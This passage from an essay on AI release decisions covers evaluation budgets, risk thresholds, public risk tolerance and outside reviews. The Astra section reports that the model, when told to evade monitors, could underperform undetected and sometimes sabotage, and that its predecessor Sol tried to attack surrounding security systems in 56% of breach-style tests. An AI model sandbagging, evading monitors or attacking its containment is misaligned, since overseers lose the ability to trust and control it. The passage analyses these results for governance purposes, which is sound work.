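A developer could instead divide the money before comparing individual tests. One budget would pay for tests that check for severe dangers and have to finish before a release. Another would pay for user trials, tracking after release and other studies of harms that develop over months or years. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction, recommending that dangerous capabilities be tested before deployment and that other effects be followed across occupations and groups of people as AI use spreads.

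Separate budgets for release testing and slower research make sense because a six-month study of students can't fit into a two-week release schedule, and the biologists who test for weapons wouldn't be the people running it. Separate budgets also stop urgent security problems from using up the research money every time. Expert threat models can guide the release-testing budget, while public values have more influence on the research budget, where they are more likely to change how much a test is worth.

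Monitoring needs a continuing budget because test results go out of date. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants. They estimated that after about five weeks, uncertainty about its reliability had grown as large as the biggest change they had seen from an update. The estimate is imprecise and comes from one agent, but a single test before launch can't show how a product will behave a year later.

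Separate budgets still require someone to choose the split, which may preserve the company's existing priorities. The EPA's experience shows how hard it can be to move money once each programme has its own. The second budget could also end up funding studies that nobody acts on. Leicht warns in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that doing nothing after an evaluation can become normal. Some risks don't fit neatly into either budget. Manipulation, for instance, requires both a quick test of what a model can do and a slow study of whether it changes people's views in ordinary use.

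Still, separate budgets with a small minimum for each major concern are a better starting point than a single list. All the other rules require someone to compare a test that protects against a rare pandemic with one that protects students' skills, and the figures for that comparison are too uncertain to rely on for every purchase. With two budgets, a developer can compare similar tests with some confidence and make the harder comparison only when it reviews the split, perhaps once a year.

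At that review, the company should compare the least valuable test it funded from each budget with the most valuable one it turned down in the other. If another biology benchmark would add 2 units of value for each unit spent and an unfunded trial of a tutoring product would add 5, some money should move to the trial. The second budget should also cover repairs, because finding that students are learning less doesn't help them if the company can't afford to change the product.

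## Which results should hold up a release

After a worrying test result, a developer can refuse to release the model, release it with safeguards, release it and watch for harm, or only report the result.

| Response | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse release | The harm would be severe and no available safeguard reduces it enough | Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release |
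| Release with safeguards | Filters, access limits or monitoring can make the risk tolerable | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted its cybersecurity abilities |
| Release and monitor | The harm builds up gradually and the developer can change the product in time | OpenAI estimates how many ChatGPT users seem emotionally attached to it |
| Only report | Holding back one model would do little to prevent the harm | Developers publish scores on office and legal tasks |

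A developer can change its response, as Anthropic did when it put a model of the same class as Mythos Preview on general sale two months later. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest that, as an intermediate step, a bad result could oblige a company to run more in-depth tests or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

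### When a result should stop a launch

The case for holding up a release is strongest when the harm is irreversible, the developer couldn't correct the problem after launch, and the test predicts the harm well.

Even when a harm is irreversible for its victims, the developer may still be able to protect everyone else. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot does 1 unit of harm a week, and the developer needs eight weeks to notice it and two to fix it, for a total of 10 units. If finding the flaw before launch would require a delay that does 50 units of harm, it is better to release the model and monitor it. But if the flaw lets someone make a pathogen, one conversation in the first week could lead to 10,000 units of harm, and a later fix would not prevent it.

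The same test result can be a good enough reason to withhold a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but not to block its release as an online service. If the model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can correct a mistake after release by adding a filter or withdrawing the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy that the company can't change or withdraw.

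A developer also has to notice a problem to correct it, so if a safeguard is the reason a release is acceptable, the developer has to keep testing the safeguard after launch. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen conversations. It retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

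Cybersecurity tests predict harm better than biology tests. Testers can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer, which closely resembles the attacks they fear. No biology test comes that close, and high scores on laboratory questions poorly predicted how much AI helped the novices in Active Site's trial. When a developer lacks a good test for a catastrophic danger, it should keep its safeguards whatever the results of the tests it has.

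### What happened with Astra

On August 6, 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

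Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense when waiting for certainty about a harm could be disastrous. It would be a poor rule to apply to every harm, because a developer can almost never rule out that a model will make some users more dependent on it.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On that version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke through a well-protected browser's defences and ran commands on the computer.

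OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released Astra two days later, four weeks after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI also monitored the model for unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

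The published results don't clearly show whether these safeguards were enough. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. If an attacker's attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as filters outside the model and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. Still, a refusal rate above 90% doesn't by itself show that a persistent attacker will fail.

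Monitoring has limits too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the breach of Hugging Face a week after it happened. OpenAI has since added more monitoring, but its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage.

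OpenAI released Astra with this weakness because it generally respected restrictions better than Sol did. For example, in tests modelled on the Hugging Face breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. That is real progress, but OpenAI's framework gives no number for how much remaining risk is acceptable.

### Frequent harms need limits on their rate

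A single catastrophe can justify stopping a launch, but some smaller harms are almost certain to affect someone when hundreds of millions of people use a product. A developer needs a limit on how often those smaller harms occur.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of emotional or mental health problems in their conversations. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Multiplying the two gives the number of people involved:

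| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. The estimates are also more than a year old and predate several new models. If the rate of emotional attachment had stayed the same, every additional 100 million weekly users would include 150,000 emotionally attached people.

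Small detection errors can greatly distort estimates of such low rates. Suppose 0.05% of users are actually attached, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.145% of users, nearly three times the true share, and more than two-thirds of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

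Nor do the figures show that ChatGPT caused these problems. Many users would have been suicidal or psychotic anyway, and some may have turned to the chatbot because they were already in distress. A developer has little control over how many such people use its product, but it can control how often the model answers them badly. The number of people who get a bad answer in a week is roughly

weekly users × share at risk × share answered badly

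If a release limit is set only as a percentage, the number of people harmed can grow with the number of users. Among the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal intent each week, a 5% failure rate would affect 60,000 and a 1% rate would affect 12,000. If the number of weekly users doubled, the developer would have to halve the 1% rate to 0.5% to keep the number affected at 12,000.

Tests before launch can't confirm very low failure rates. If a model answers 1,000 representative conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence), which would mean about 3,600 people a week. OpenAI's test conversations are deliberately difficult, so they can't measure the rate in ordinary use. A limited release would measure it better, because offering the new model to 1% of users for a week would reach about 12,000 people with signs of suicidal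 intent. Those people would bear the risk, so the model should first do at least as well as its predecessor on the difficult conversations.

A practical rule would therefore delay the release if results on the difficult conversations clearly declined before launch. During a limited release, it would stop the developer from offering the model to more people if the failure rate exceeded the limit. OpenAI already measures failures in real use. It estimated that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies by about 80% in conversations about emotional reliance and by 65% in those about suicide and self-harm, but it did not say what rate would be low enough.

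Teenagers and other vulnerable users may need a separate, stricter limit. American oil and gas facilities already have to meet stricter risk limits for people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

### How other industries set tolerable risk

Many industries state in advance how much risk they will accept. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Between such limits, many industries require companies to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

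A common safety limit is a one-in-a-million chance of death per person per year, but this would be far too lenient for a global catastrophe. With eight billion people in the world, it permits an average of 8,000 deaths a year. A 0.8% annual chance of a disaster that kills a million random people gives the same average. Few people would regard such a chance as safe, even though each person's risk would be only one in a million.

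Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a review that found that the acceptable annual probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. An AI regulator copying another industry's limit would have to choose among limits that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

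Current estimates of AI risk may exceed the most lenient of these limits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's second biosecurity survey, the median forecast was a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. If AI accounted for a tenth of that, the risk from AI would be 0.03%, or 300 times one in a million. The comparison is rough because the limits usually apply to one plant or activity rather than a whole technology.

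Regulators have set their limits in three ways. Some looked at the risks people already accept, such as driving. Most copied another industry or country. A few, notably in shipping, weighed risks against benefits. Shipping regulators used company revenue to measure how much benefit aviation provided for each death it risked, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

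### Proposed limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies set risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be. For example, a company could require that its model raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. It would then work out which abilities would push the risk over that limit and use them to set its capability thresholds. For now, it would base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because testers can measure abilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate risk.

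The main advantage of a risk limit is that the company commits to it beforehand. After spending heavily on a model, the company has a strong incentive to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also show whether the company tolerates far more danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. But a strict limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors judge separate steps in a threat model, so that none of them controls the total.

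A risk threshold also needs boundaries, which can exclude some of the public's fears. One example definition from Koessler and colleagues covers harm caused directly by developing, deploying or using a model. It includes harm to users and harm by criminals, but not harm to workers whom AI displaces. Time limits also matter, because a threshold that covered only the next 12 months would miss a biological weapon that took several years to make.

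By late 2025 at least one developer had made little progress towards setting limits on the risk it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave its framework 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because the framework never explicitly stated one. The assessment recommends that the company state the most risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the established practice is to set criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before analysing the risk.

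Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses risk in words rather than numbers. Its misalignment argument combines claims such as that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. One reader might take these to mean a 20% chance of the capabilities, a 5% chance of the misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail, which multiply to 0.4%. Another might choose 5%, 0.5% and 20%, which multiply to 0.005%. Both readers could call the result "low", although the first figure is 80 times the second.

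Verbal ratings let a company avoid false precision, but they can't show whether it has met a numerical limit. They also make it easier to change the standard after seeing the result. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a related dispute. Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, counted this among its failures, while Amodei defended it as necessary flexibility. Flexibility is useful when knowledge changes quickly, but outsiders need some way to tell whether a company had good reason to revise its standard or did so for convenience.

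### What risk people say they would accept

Few surveys ask people how much AI risk they would tolerate. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes one that asked 933 Australians. 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

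The headline comparison with aviation is weaker than these answers. Noetel likens the estimated risk from AI to five large airliners crashing every day. At about 300 people per aircraft, that is roughly 550,000 deaths a year, compared with about 150 in commercial aviation. But the comparison is based on forecasts of a 2–12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, so it turns a possible disaster into an average yearly death toll.

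People who want AI to be as safe as aviation may also mean "very safe" rather than one failure in a billion flight-hours. The question about a ten-year delay is more useful because it includes both a benefit and a drawback. But it is easier to accept a delay when answering a survey than to give up a medicine that AI might have helped discover.

### Outside checks on a company's decision

METR's reviews of Anthropic show the value and limits of independent expertise in a release decision. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far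 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable successor may not be safe, but a good safeguard could protect people from both models.

METR reached a similar verdict on another part of the same report in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had admitted in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

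METR's access improved between the two reviews, but the public didn't see much more. For the earlier review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied far more private information, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see.

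The reviews also came too late to hold up a release. The October review concerned models from July, and Anthropic had launched newer ones in September. In March, METR (2026) had judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", but acknowledged it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use. Reviewers who have to decide before launch won't have that reassurance. For their verdict to affect the release, they need earlier access to the model and a deadline that allows time for a proper review.

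The US government, unlike METR, has blocked access to a model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

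An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what risks the public should bear. But The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. If citizens don't know which results would lead the government to intervene, they can't judge whether the threshold is too strict, too lenient or set for political reasons.

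### Whom people trust to decide

In Anthropic's survey, Americans trusted governments only slightly more than AI companies to make decisions about AI. About 20% trusted the federal government, 19% state and local government and 20% international bodies, compared with 15% for the companies and 43% for independent experts. Their distrust of companies therefore doesn't mean they want to leave every decision to the government.

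People agree more about independent standards than about who should set them. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed this. Almost three-quarters had little or no trust in AI company leaders. 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and 47% wanted the companies to slow down.

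The wording of the question also matters. When Anthropic asked people to choose the three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, only 27% included slowing development for safety. Legal liability for harm was the most popular choice, at 47%, and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. Quinnipiac asked directly about pace, after the autumn warnings. Support for slowing down may have grown, but many people may also prefer other remedies when offered them.

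Liability works well for harms with identifiable victims, such as the family of a child whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm. It works badly for catastrophes so large that no company could pay for the damage, and the power to stop a release matters most in those cases. Anthropic has proposed mandatory independent testing and government authority to block or recall dangerous models. Its current policy has a weaker check, under which the trust that helps oversee the company can request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

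### Should the public set the limit?

One way to combine public values with expertise is to have the public's representatives decide how much risk is tolerable, while experts estimate how much risk a model creates. Koessler and colleagues support a version of this, since they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds.

The division is imperfect because experts make value judgements while they estimate. They have to decide which deaths to attribute to a model, how far ahead to look and what to compare the model with. For example, a company that counts its competitors' future models as part of the existing danger will judge its own contribution to be smaller.

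Disagreement among experts raises the same problem. Suppose the public accepts a 0.1% annual risk of some disaster, and experts' median estimate for a new model is 0.02%, but a worried minority raises the mean to 0.22%. The model passes if judged by the median but fails if judged by the mean, so whoever chooses between them also decides how much weight the minority gets.

The public can't set its limit without experts either. To decide how much risk to accept, people need estimates of a model's benefits and of what would be lost by delaying its release. Their answers to the Australian question might change if the same ten-year delay reduced the risk from 0.5% to 0.05%. Another difficulty, raised by Kahan's work on culture and risk, is that people's values can influence which estimates they believe.

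These objections are reasons to coordinate the two tasks, but different people can still be responsible for each. Drink-driving laws deal with a simpler version of the problem. Legislators choose the limit for alcohol in a driver's blood, and the rules also specify how to measure it and what margin of error to allow, so the police can't switch to a more convenient method after seeing the result. A public body that set limits for AI could likewise decide in advance which harms count, what the baseline is and how to combine conflicting estimates. Experts would advise on these choices and explain their consequences, and the body would revise them on a published schedule as the evidence improved.

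How much the public can usefully decide would still depend on the harm. A developer can count bad replies to suicidal users every week, so a public body could set a maximum rate and auditors could check it. The risk of an engineered pandemic can't be measured by a similar count, and a precise limit might give a false impression of control. The public's most important choice for that risk is how cautious to be when experts disagree, including whether a developer must show that a model is safe or a regulator must show that it is dangerous.
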